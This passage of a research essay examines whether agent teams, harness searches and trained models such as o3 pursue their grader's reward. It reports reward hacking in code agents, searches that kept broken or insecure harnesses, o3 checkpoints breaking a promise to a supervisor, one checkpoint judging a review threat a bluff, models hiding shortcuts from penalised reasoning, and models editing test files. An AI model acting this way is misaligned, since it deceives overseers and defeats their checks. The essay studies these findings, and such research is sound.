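However, Yu and colleagues found narrow habits by reading the code. One harness from the Darwin Gödel Machine treated every bug as an out-of-bounds read, in which a program reads memory beyond the end of a block of data, and always attributed it to the code that decodes a particular text format. Another had a fixed sequence of repairs for out-of-bounds writes, and a third attributed the bug to the program reserving slightly too little memory for a certain kind of text. Each assumption was right often enough on the search tasks for the search to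 keep the harness.

Harmony Harness tries to prevent this by dividing a harness into a general part and a part for the current benchmark. Before each edit, a language model considers whether the agent could find the relevant fact itself at run time. If so, the edit goes in the general part and must not hard-code the fact. Another operation looks for hard-coded assumptions and either moves them or replaces them with a way to look up the answer.

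When Yu and colleagues moved a harness to the other benchmark, they loaded only its general part. The harness evolved on BaxBench produced working, secure code on 70.0% of SecRepoBench tasks, compared with 46.7% for the original harness and 36.7% for one that Meta-Harness had evolved on BaxBench. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also report that gains from a harness search carried over to four new benchmarks.

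Another of Yu and colleagues' experiments shows how little a perfect search score can mean. They let the model that proposes changes read the grader's raw error messages, and accepted any new harness that passed at least as many functional tests as its parent. The search ended with a harness that scored 100% on functionality, security and the two combined, on tasks where the original harness had managed 46.7% combined. But when they looked at the code it wrote, the code wasn't secure. (To detect edits that fit only the search tasks, they also subtract an edit's gain on held-out tasks from its gain on the search tasks.)

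If the grader's files aren't protected, a search can also end up favouring harnesses that tamper with them.

A search may even keep a change that breaks a component, because the change improves the measured score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop in which one language model rated code quality from 1 to 5 and another rewrote the rater's instructions to bring its ratings closer to those of human experts. The second model replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder. The rater then wrote prose without ratings, and the evaluation program silently recorded a 3 for everything. Since 3 was closer to the human average than the rater's earlier 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the search kept the broken instructions.

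### Agents that can see the score

In most of these searches, the finished team has no access to its own score, but agents that improve code by trial and error do. They run public tests on each version and use the results to write the next. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, compared agents' progress on public evaluations with their progress on hidden ones across thousands of runs by three frontier models in five agent set-ups.

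On KernelBench, where agents speed up programs for graphics chips, 73.8% of optimizations improved the public score without improving the hidden one. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems, the figure was 46.8%. Longer runs had higher rates, rising from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Having the agent stop and criticize its own work reduced the rate on KernelBench by 17 to 19 points in some cases, but it had no consistent effect on ALE-Bench and sometimes made the problem worse.

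The study calls all of this reward hacking, but its measure doesn't require intent to cheat. An agent that honestly tries many changes and keeps those that raise the public score will also keep some that only suit the public tests. In such a run, the agent acts as the outer process and may well be pursuing the public score. The code is the artifact it produces and has no goal of its own.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with 30 programming projects, from a small data-format reader to an operating-system kernel. Agents can see tests of individual features, such as single database commands. Hidden tests combine those features in ways the written specification already requires. Nearly all agents passed almost all of the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap was 43 to 48 points under all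 three search strategies, and more search steps did not reliably close it.

Zhao and colleagues treat any such gap as evidence that the agent gamed the visible tests. That seems right in one case, where the agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table. But the gaps were larger for weaker models, and the worst gaps grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in project size. We would also expect this pattern if the agents were trying to build the whole system and couldn't, since a weak programmer can get each database command working separately and still fail to make them work together.

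### Habit or missing skill?

Before blaming a failure on habit, one has to check that the team could have done better. There is good evidence that So and colleagues' true/false teams could have. AFlow's one-word prompt scored 38.2% on legal questions, while the same model scored 61.7% with the prompt "Solve it." The model had the skill, and the legal questions are clearly not true/false questions, so the one-word prompt lowered its score. An agent might have been trying to follow its instructions, but then its aim was obedience, and accuracy was only a side effect that disappeared when the questions changed.

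The Darwin Gödel Machine's 0% is harder to interpret. The attack is hidden from the agent while it works, so the agent can't check whether its code is secure. Even a harness that did all it could for security might have done no better than the original if it had learned to handle only a few kinds of bug. The code Yu and colleagues read shows that habit was involved, because it sent every repair down the same path whatever the bug.

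In the workshop study and *SpecBench*, a poor hidden score is weak evidence about whether the agent pursued the visible score. An agent that cared only about the public tests would fail the hidden tests, but so would an honest agent without enough skill.

Doing well on new tasks doesn't prove that a team pursues the metric, either, because some habits work almost everywhere. Compiling a program and reading the error messages helps with every kind of bug. A bad habit can transfer too. Suppose the software company gives its bug-report team the reports for a new phone app that the tester can't run. The tester can't reproduce any of the bugs, so the editor closes every report, and the closure rate rises from 81% to 100%.

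## Do trained language models pursue what their grader rewards?

Most teams consist of language models that a developer trained with rewards before anyone gave them a role. Each member may have an aim from that training that does not appear in its prompt or in the message routes. It may have kept habits that used to score well, or it may have learned to care about whatever its grader rewards.

Turner's figure of 8 tampering cases in 33,000 trials comes from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), which looked for the crudest sign of such an aim. Carson Denison and colleagues trained models on tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, starting with flattery, and then gave them a chance to edit their own reward function. Turner stresses how rarely the model did so. But none of the earlier tasks had rewarded editing the reward function, so even eight cases mean that gaming sometimes extended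 to worse behavior.

Tampering can become common when training rewards it. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) trained models with reinforcement learning in four environments, each with a loophole, such as a score field the models could manipulate. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes, and their ordinary task performance sometimes stayed level or improved as they did. The exploits carried over to other settings only to a limited extent. Turner's trash-collecting robot would behave similarly if it hit the reward button by accident early in training.

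A reward-seeker that never tampers is much harder to detect. If the grader rewards what the developer intended, a model that aims for a high score will write the same program as one that aims to do the job well.

### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Researchers can test whether a model follows its grader or its developer by making it believe that the two want different things. Stating the conflict in the prompt doesn't work reliably, because capable models suspect a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* includes a transcript in which a model sides with the users because it expects graders to reward that choice. Reading the model's written reasoning isn't enough either, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down.

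Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, published another approach in July 2026. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour causally depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers change this belief by finetuning the model (training it a little further) on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and textbooks.

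In one set of documents, OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher marks to programs that build lists with a list comprehension, a compact one-line form in the Python language, while users prefer an ordinary loop. A second copy of the same model gets documents with the two preferences swapped. Both forms do the same job, so a model that cares only about working code has no reason to change its style. The grader gap is

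grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f),

where f is a feature such as list comprehensions and ¬f is its opposite, G is the grader, and D is the opposing party, such as the users. The first term is how often the model uses f after learning that the grader prefers f and the users prefer ¬f. The second is how often it uses f after learning the reverse.

Suppose the first copy uses list comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%. The gap is then +40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that always used comprehensions would have a gap of zero, because the subtraction removes any habit the two copies share. A model that followed the users' preferences would have a negative gap.

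The researchers needed to set the two parties against each other. In earlier experiments, they changed a model's beliefs about one party at a time, and its behaviour shifted by roughly the same amount whichever party the documents described. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, was given documents saying that EU law favoured comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must want to comply with EU law, and switched to comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learns only what the grader likes might assume that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake.

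The documents also leave out how AI models behave. If they had described models obeying graders, the finetuned copy might simply have imitated those models.

For most comparisons, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* converts each rate p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), before subtracting. A change from 50% to 60% counts as 0.41, and a change from 98% to 99% as 0.70. Without this step, a model that already used comprehensions nearly all the time could show only a small gap, even if it strongly sought its grader's reward.

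### What changed while o3 was training

Højmark and colleagues used the method on several checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) of OpenAI's o3, from a training run that targeted only capabilities and included no safety training. They tested three coding style choices: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether a program should catch errors or stop at once. The possible authorities were the grader, the users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation. The regulation served as a control because the models had little reason to care about it.

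The average grader gap rose from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever party the grader was compared with. Gaps between the other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little, so the late checkpoints had not simply become more obedient to everyone they read about.

The rise was clear on short Python problems and on a task in which the model has to make a promise, but weaker and less certain on ethical dilemmas and longer programming exercises. The models may have been less disposed to satisfy the grader in those settings, or they may have failed to recall what the documents said.

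The next experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. In the promise task, an agent needs a restricted tool to finish its work, but to get the necessary access it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the opposite. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

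| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Among the copies that believed the grader rewards honesty, the late checkpoint kept its word more often than the early one. The other half of the experiment shows that much of the late checkpoint's honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewards. Without that half, a developer would conclude that training had made the model more honest.

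In one transcript, selected by the researchers as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalls that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It works out that the unit tests will fail if it keeps its promise, but it still makes the promise and then uses the tool. In a second test, where the agent can succeed only by falsifying regulatory reports, the gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

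The gaps are more informative than the separate percentages. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises, probably because they reminded the model of honesty in general. The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it was given any documents.

This is much stronger evidence of reward-seeking than cheating on a test, because the model's behaviour changed when only its belief about the grader had changed. A fixed habit of finishing tasks at any cost would have produced similar figures in both columns. The evidence still falls short of the result Turner said would prove him wrong, since the model didn't tamper with its reward. In the promise task, it also finished the job it had been given.

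### Models with known loyalties

A measurement like this needs checking on models whose aims the experimenters already know. Højmark and colleagues made three such models by finetuning gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They trained one to please the users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The training examples came from a workspace in which the three parties' wishes conflicted. For each model, they kept only the runs that did what its assigned party wanted, and rewrote the reasoning so that it presented pleasing that party as the model's own goal.

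On short Python problems, the method identified the right loyalty every time. For example, the model loyal to the grader favored the grader over the users by 81 points on comprehensions. On the other three tests, however, the model loyal to the users leaned slightly towards the grader.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* attributes this to the model, not the method. Gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader before this training, and separate checks found that loyalty to users was the weakest of the three. Compared with the original model, the finetuned one had moved towards the users, as it should have. The explanation is plausible, but it means that one cannot rely on a single gap by itself. Comparing two versions of the same model, such as an early and a late checkpoint, is safer because any bias in the documents affects both.

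The researchers also had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked. If the method found no gap in a new model, they could not be sure whether the model was indifferent to its grader or the documents had failed to change its beliefs.

A harder check used two models that Redwood Research had independently trained to reward-hack. Both had learned to pass programming tests by editing the test files. The table shows the grader gap on comprehensions, in percentage points, averaged over the three parties set against the grader.

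| Model | Original | After reward-hacking training |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

The documents never mentioned test files, and editing a test file is unrelated to how a program builds its lists. A model that had learned only to edit test files would have had no reason to adopt the grader's preferences about code. The result therefore suggests that training on a narrow form of cheating gave gpt-oss-120b a much broader tendency to please its grader. Redwood already had the impression that this model learned reward-seeking faster than Kimi K2.5 did, which fits the difference between the two.

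### Reward as an end or as a means

The grader gap doesn't show why a model wants the grader's approval. A model that values approval for its own sake and a schemer that needs approval to avoid retraining would both change their behaviour if they learned that what the grader rewards had changed. Højmark and colleagues deliberately include both in their definition.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, which studies the same o3 training run, shows how hard they are to tell apart. The prompt contains an instruction about what kind of number to output and, beside it, a hint that an odd number will earn a reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one. It also followed hints labelled "score" or "grade", but not ones labelled "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't simply following any conspicuous hint. It even decoded a hint written in a notoriously hard-to-read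 programming language.

Warnings reduced this behaviour but did not end it. The late checkpoint sometimes acted on the hint even after reading that doing so would be misaligned and would lead a person to review its reasoning. In some of those runs, it concluded that the threat of review was a bluff.

One reader argued that behaviour this blatant points to a model that seeks immediate reward, because a schemer would avoid drawing attention to itself. A researcher who had worked with the model disagreed, arguing that it might reasonably expect developers who caught it cheating in a toy test to release it anyway, or at least not to retrain it heavily. The researcher added that the model might have acquired a longer-term aim during training and then fallen into the habit of going straight for the reward because that usually worked. The researcher doubted that this model was secretly pursuing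 a long-term plan, because it wasn't capable enough, but thought nobody could say which kind of reward-seeker it was.

This model responds to almost any question about reward by speculating at length about what the questioner wants it to think. Redwood Research's honest test would otherwise be the natural way to find out whether the model pursues what its grader rewards, but the model's answer would be open to nearly any interpretation.

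Unlike these checkpoints, the o3 that OpenAI released had gone through safety training, and it followed the reward hints less often than the late checkpoint did. Safety training may have removed some of the reward-seeking or taught the model to recognize such tests. The researcher thinks it did both, and notes that the released o3 still cheats on some real tasks.

Evidence from newer models is less direct. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* notes that when Anthropic altered Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader while the model worked, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. So thoughts about the grader affected what Fable 5 did, at least during training. That makes it hard to argue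 that such models only carry out habits, but it doesn't establish that reward is their main aim.

### Training on the written reasoning

Developers often look for such thoughts in a model's written reasoning, but training can change what a model writes without making it behave better. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run, which was not part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well as its answers.

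Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent over the run, while features of the solutions associated with cheating increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this episode as a reason Google doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning.

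The grader's score depended partly on the text of the model's reasoning, so a run in which the model took a shortcut and discussed it scored worse than one in which it took the same shortcut silently. Training therefore shifted the weights towards silence. This would happen even to a model that had never thought about its grader. The model may have learned to hide its cheating from the grader, but the figures can be explained without assuming that.

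A model whose reasoning never mentions reward might not pursue it, or training might have penalized mentioning it, and researchers can't tell which from the reasoning alone. The contrastive method has an advantage here because it compares models' behavior rather than their reasoning.

### From the members to the team

Suppose every agent on the bug-report team is a thorough reward-seeker, with the largest possible grader gap. The team as a whole may still not pursue the share of reports closed, because each agent seeks the approval of the grader it has in mind. That is most likely the grader from its own training, which the developer ran before the company collected its 500 reports. The search program's score never changed any agent's weights, and it does not appear in the prompts.

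Suppose the writer's grader ran unit tests, the tester's grader rewarded it for every problem it listed, and the editor's grader penalized it for approving flawed work. After training, the writer produces fixes that pass the tests. The tester reports a problem in 60% of them, even if it is only a slightly misaligned label, and the editor sends back every fix with a reported problem.

The team has time for three rounds on each report. If every fix is in fact good and the rounds are independent, the chance that a report meets a complaint in all three is

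0.6³ ≈ 0.22.

About 22% of the reports therefore stay open, although the company could have closed every one after the first round. All three agents have done excellent work by the standards of the graders they have in mind, and none of them is failing to seek reward.

These agents also wouldn't adjust to a change in the company's metric. Suppose the company stops counting closed reports and starts counting customers who confirm that their bug is gone. The tester keeps listing crooked labels, because it has learned nothing new about the grader whose reward it pursues. If someone convinced it that its own grader now penalizes trivial complaints, it would stop at once, and the closure rate would rise whether or not the company still counted closures.

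A single sentence in the prompts could change this. If the company wrote "your work is graded by the share of reports closed", reward-seeking agents might accept that as the measure they are graded on and look for ways to raise it, including unwelcome ones such as writing off difficult reports. Agents that acted from habit would be less likely to respond to the sentence, so a team of reward-seekers could be much easier to steer towards the company's metric, for better or worse. But reward-seekers might also take the sentence for a test and do whatever they thought the tester wanted.

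A member may also have a grader inside the team. Højmark and colleagues use "grader" broadly enough to include a monitor that watches a model after release. The editor reads the writer's work and accepts or rejects it, so a reward-seeking writer might well seek the editor's approval. It could get approval by fixing the bug or by describing a poor fix persuasively. If the writer's training had also discouraged it from mentioning shortcuts, the editor would have less information for judging the work. This is only a possibility, because the experiments on o3 and gpt-oss-120b tested one model at a time.

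The same model may also seek reward in one role but not in another. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* treats reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given kind of task. A model might think hard about graders when it writes code, because that work resembles its training, but rely on ordinary politeness when it answers a customer. If the company used that model for all three roles, the writer and the tester might be reward-seekers while the editor was not.

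The gap between members and team is narrower when developers train the members on the team's result. In Avalon-M1, an agent that sought a high score from its training grader would at least be pursuing the team's result. In Kimi K2.5's Agent Swarm, that is true only of the orchestrator. The subagents were frozen, so any score they had learned to seek measured something else.

It remains unclear whether Kimi K2.5 seeks its grader's approval at all. Its original gap of only 2 points is weak evidence that it doesn't, because the invented documents described OpenAI's grader, and Moonshot's model had little reason to treat that grader as its own.

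## When does a team itself optimize, and for what?

Reward-seeking members are neither necessary nor sufficient to make a team an optimizer. The simplest way for a team to optimize is to produce several candidate answers, score each one and return the best. Such a team searches among options by an explicit standard every time it runs, so it meets even Hubinger and colleagues' strict definition of an optimizer. Its objective is the score from its internal evaluator, which may differ from the metric the outer process used to choose the team.

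### Eight drafts of every fix

Suppose the software company redesigns its bug-report team. The writer produces eight drafts of each fix, the tester runs automatic tests on all of them, and the editor sends out one that passes, picking at random if several do. Correct drafts always pass. On the company's usual reports, each draft has a 30% chance of being correct, a 10% chance of being wrong but passing anyway, and a 60% chance of being wrong and failing.

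If the drafts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.6⁸ ≈ 0.98.

Three quarters of the drafts that pass are correct, so the team sends out a correct fix in about 0.98 × 0.75 ≈ 74% of cases.

The company then expands into payroll software, which its tests cover poorly. Each draft now has a 0.1 probability of being correct and a 0.3 probability of being wrong but passing the tests.

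| | Usual reports | Payroll reports |
|---|---|---|
| At least one draft passes | 98% | 98% |
| At least one draft is correct | 94% | 57% |
| The team sends out a correct fix | 74% | 25% |

By its own objective, the team does exactly as well on payroll reports as on the usual ones. But in about 32% of payroll cases, the team sends out a wrong draft even though at least one of the eight is correct. Writing more drafts would barely help. With 64, at least one would almost always be correct, but the team would still send out a correct one only 25% of the time. A team that searches can therefore fail in a new domain as badly as a team that follows a fixed habit.

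If the company's metric is the share of fixes that are correct, this team pursues it only to the extent that its tests still track correctness when the work changes. An evaluator may stop tracking correctness, because it can itself be a heuristic selected for agreeing with the metric on old tasks. Wahi tuned a judge model's instructions until its ratings exactly matched human ones on 80% of a set of 15 code directories. With the same instructions, the ratings matched on only 51.9% of the full set of 54 repositories.

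The quality of the writer matters too. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) used the original tests of two programming benchmarks to select solutions, then checked these solutions with larger sets of tests. Those from weaker models were more likely to fail the larger sets. Replacing the writer with a cheaper, weaker model could therefore lower the share of passing drafts that are correct, even with the same tests.

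Evaluators that give scores can cause a different problem, in which searching too much makes the result worse. Suppose 40% of a team's drafts are good, 58% are mediocre, and 2% are broken but come with a very convincing explanation. A judge model gives the good drafts 8 out of 10, the mediocre ones 5, and the broken ones 10, and the team returns the draft with the highest score. If it writes one draft, it returns a good one 40% of the time. With eight drafts the figure rises to 84%, but with 64 it falls to 27%, because the 64 usually include at least one broken draft. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives this rise and fall for a broad class of methods that choose by an imperfect score. Its remedy is to adjust how much the system searches, so that it stops before the decline.

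An evaluator may also share the writer's mistakes. In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a false statement to the descriptions of programming tasks but didn't change the tasks or the hidden tests of correctness. A model wrote 64 programs for each task, and the system chose one using model-written tests. With a 7-billion-parameter model on one benchmark, the false statement barely changed how often the 64 programs included a correct one (84.0% of tasks with it, 83.6% without), but it reduced how often the system chose a correct one from 72.6% of tasks to 64.7%.

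The misleading description affected both the programs and the tests, so fewer tests tried inputs that would have exposed the mistake. When He and colleagues removed the false statement only from the instructions for writing tests, the system overlooked correct programs less often. They used small or older models, and current ones may be harder to mislead.

Some designers try to keep the internal score reliable. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a system that writes its own test for a bug and then searches for a patch that scores well on it. The system accepts a test only if the buggy program fails it, since a test that the program already passes gives no information about the repair. A separate grader, which the search never consults, measures the final result.

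### Members that know what counts

A team can also optimize without a generate-and-score step in its code, if its members know the metric and plan how to improve it. Suppose the company tells the editor that it judges the team by the share of reports closed. An editor that wanted to raise this share could predict the effect of closing a report, sending it back or asking the customer for details, and then choose the option most likely to raise it. This search would happen in the model's reasoning, so nobody would find it by reading the team's code.

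Whether the whole team then pursues the metric depends on the editor's influence over the other agents. If the editor can rewrite their instructions, one informed planner may be enough to direct the team toward the metric. If it can only accept or reject their work, the team may keep missing chances to raise the share because neither the writer nor the tester is looking for them.

Agents can also find out about the metric without being told. In some of Wahi's early experiments, agents had access to files containing results from previous evaluations, and some agents read the expected answers there. The runs that exploited these files all scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9% across six sets of tasks.

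Training is another source of such knowledge, as the experiments on reward-seeking show. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of the coding-tool company Cursor describes a model that sometimes recognizes a simulated training environment and tries tricks there to get more reward, but behaves differently in real use. He said this in an interview and gave no figures. If he is right, a team member might plan for its score only where it expects a grader, and the team could pursue a metric during evaluation and ignore it in real use.

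### A new team for every question

Workflow search usually ends before anyone uses the team, but some newer systems search again for every question. *Dynamic Harness Search* (Sagar, Li and colleagues, October 2026) presents one called SHIFT. A small language model, the architect, starts with a single coding agent that has no tools. It can add agents, instructions, tools and routes for sending work back, and it predicts how useful each resulting team would be. Usefulness is the chance of success minus a penalty for computing costs, delays, and extra agents and tools.

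SHIFT explores sequences of additions with the same kind of tree search that AlphaZero uses to explore moves. In simplified form, at each team design s it follows the addition a that maximizes

Q(s, a) + c · P(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q is the average predicted usefulness of the designs that the search has reached through that addition. P is the architect's initial estimate of how promising the addition is, N counts visits, and c sets how much weight unexplored options get. Rarely tried additions therefore get a bonus, which shrinks as the search visits them more. SHIFT runs only the team it finally chooses, and runs none during the search.

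This search optimizes for usefulness, which depends on token use as well as accuracy. On multi-hop questions, teams of four or more agents were 9 percentage points more accurate in training than single agents, but they used 13 times as many tokens and were slightly less useful overall. An architect that predicts usefulness well will therefore often choose fewer agents for these questions, even though a larger team would be more likely to answer correctly. On questions about financial documents, larger teams were about 50 points more accurate, which more than made up for using 22 times as many tokens.

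SHIFT answered 79.9% of questions correctly on average across six benchmarks, compared with 72.7% for the best of 17 rival methods. Sagar and colleagues then turned off the search and had the architect make whichever addition it rated most likely at each step. Average accuracy barely changed, at 79.8%, because training had taught the architect to imitate the choices that the search used to make. The version with search used about 30% fewer tokens, but someone who looked only at accuracy couldn't tell which version was searching.

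The team that SHIFT assembles runs once and does not need to compare anything. The optimizer is the architect together with its tree search. The company deploys both, so the artifact contains an inner optimizer even if the team that answers a particular question does not.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMAS*, describe a system from Amazon that also searches for a team for each task, but actually runs the candidates. It starts with several existing designs and tries them on the task. A language model then edits or combines them, and the system runs the new versions. It returns the team C with the highest value of

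R(q, C) = judge's mark − β · cost,

where q is the task and β determines how much cost matters. The system doesn't have the correct answer, so a language model judges the results. When Hu, Zhang and colleagues scored candidates by the true result instead, accuracy rose by between 1.5 and 3.4 points on three benchmarks. In their tests, then, the judge's mark was a fairly good substitute. Searching for five rounds instead of three slightly lowered accuracy on the two benchmarks where they tried it. That could be noise, or an early sign of the decline that comes from searching too hard by an imperfect score.

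### Judging each step without comparing teams

An unrelated system also called *EvoMAS* (Xu, Ke and colleagues, May 2026) divides a long task into stages and chooses a new team for each. A planner picks the next piece of work, and a small trained network, the adapter, selects agents from a fixed pool. After those agents finish, an evaluator decides whether the work succeeded, failed or needs refining, and gives a confidence rating and comments. It can also search the web to check facts. The planner and the adapter use the evaluator's verdict to decide what to do next.

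In one example, the system has to work out how long Eliud Kipchoge would take to run the shortest distance between the Earth and the Moon at his marathon pace. It finds his pace, then the distance, and then calculates the time, choosing agents separately for each stage.

The adapter draws one team at random, favoring agents that seem to suit the current stage. It never compares candidate teams, so its selection process is what Demski calls control.

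Training and operation also use different standards. Xu and colleagues trained the adapter mainly on whether the final answer was correct, partly to avoid optimizing against the evaluator's judgments. But the correct answer isn't available when the system works on a new question, so the evaluator's judgments guide its next steps instead. If the evaluator accepts a wrong distance to the Moon, the system will use that distance in later calculations.

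The larger version of this system averaged 65.0% on four sets of questions, compared with 34.8% for the best rival methods. Judging from the percentages, each set probably had only about 9 to 14 questions, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

### When training never stops

Even a team that follows fixed habits can be part of a larger system that pursues the metric, if the outer process keeps revising the team. Cursor does this with its coding agent, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle, repeated as often as every five hours, in which Cursor collects users' responses, turns them into rewards, updates the model's weights, and releases the new version after checking it for serious faults. In one comparison, this process raised the rate at which Composer's edits stayed in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up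 messages by 3.13%.

Composer is one agent, but a company could retrain a team in the same way. The example also shows how a metric can shape behaviour that looks calculated. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to avoid a bad reward by deliberately making an invalid call on a task it would probably fail.

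The training rule could have produced the same behaviour without any such calculation. On hard tasks, valid calls often ended in failure, so training made them less likely. Broken calls never counted as failures, so their share grew as the share of valid calls shrank. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. Later, Composer began avoiding risky edits by asking users clarifying questions, and Cursor changed the reward again.

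Each version of Composer might just repeat the habits it had when Cursor released it. But over a few weeks, Composer, the training process and Cursor's engineers together adapt to what users respond well to.

### Does retraining count as adapting?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) helps separate these cases by defining an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

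Their main example is a mouse standing between two squares on an icy floor. It reaches the square it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and going left finds it with probability 0.30. If experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start going left. The same should happen if the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips. Its choices depend on how its actions lead to cheese, which identifies the mouse as an agent and getting the cheese as its goal.

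A thermostat fails this test because it would keep turning the heater on in a cold room even if someone had rewired the heater to cool. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that in reinforcement learning the training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't, because the policy stays fixed after training.

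Similarly, if the software company reruns its workflow search every night, the search and the teams together are an agent whose goal is to raise the share of bug reports closed, even if no single night's team is such an agent. A prediction of how the company will handle reports next month should include the search, but a prediction of what the team will do this afternoon should not.

A team may be able to adapt even if its weights are fixed. The mouse would also keep going right if it had no way to learn that the cheese had moved. A language model can learn about a change from a message and act differently without retraining, much as Gwern's network with a memory switched levers. So a fair test compares how the team acts before and after someone tells it that the metric has changed.

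The definition is harder to apply to the team that writes eight drafts. If the company changes the tests, the team will send out different drafts. One could call this a change of policy, which would make passing the tests the team's goal. One could also say that the team still follows its old policy of sending out whatever passes, and has received different test results. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes a general objection of this kind to Kenton and colleagues' method, which relies on separate variables, called mechanisms, that describe how each part of a system responds to the others. Kenton and colleagues don't specify what makes something a mechanism, and the same system can count as an agent in a diagram with these variables but not in one without them.

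### AIDE², a search inside a search

AIDE², the system that Srikanth and colleagues built, contains two optimizers with different objectives. The inner one is an AI research agent that works like a small team, with separate steps for drafting, debugging and improving programs and a reviewer that reads the results. It receives a program and tries to raise a public score by writing one new version after another:

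x_i = a(x_{<i}, r_pub(x_{<i})).

Here a is the agent, x_{<i} stands for the versions it has written so far, and r_pub is the score it sees for each. When its budget runs out, the agent submits one version.

The outer loop then scores that submission on data the agent never saw. Averaging these private scores over all T tasks gives the agent's grade:

g(a) = (1/T) Σ_t r_priv(x̂_t),

where x̂_t is the version submitted for task t. A second agent reads the grades of earlier designs and rewrites the inner agent's code. The loop keeps a rewrite only if the grade improves, and the next rewrite starts from there. The outer agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and the inner ones on Gemini 3 Flash.

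In the eight-day main run, the loop accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that people had developed over two years. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. Choosing the best of many noisy grades exaggerates the improvement, so the more useful results come from four outside benchmarks that the search did not use. The table shows scores for agents from the main run, and higher scores are better.

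| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent from step 47 | Agent from step 85 | Human-designed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, contest algorithms | 1536 | 1713 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench, machine learning contests | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| WeatherBench 2, weather forecasting | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
| FML-Bench, machine learning research | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |

The final agent, from step 85, clearly outperformed the starting one, even on weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the search. Its lead over the human-designed agent was large on ALE-Bench but well within the margin of error on FML-Bench. All the researchers work at Weco AI, which develops both the system and the human-designed agent, so independent replication would be valuable.

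Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking on KernelBench, the graphics-chip benchmark. The agents saw only how fast each program ran by itself, but the researchers then used the programs while training three kinds of neural network. They counted a program as a hack if it had seemed more than 2% faster but then crashed or kept less than half of its speed-up. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% at step 85, compared with 39% for the human-designed agent. There were only 38 combinations of program and network, so the final agent had only about three fewer hacks than the human-designed one.

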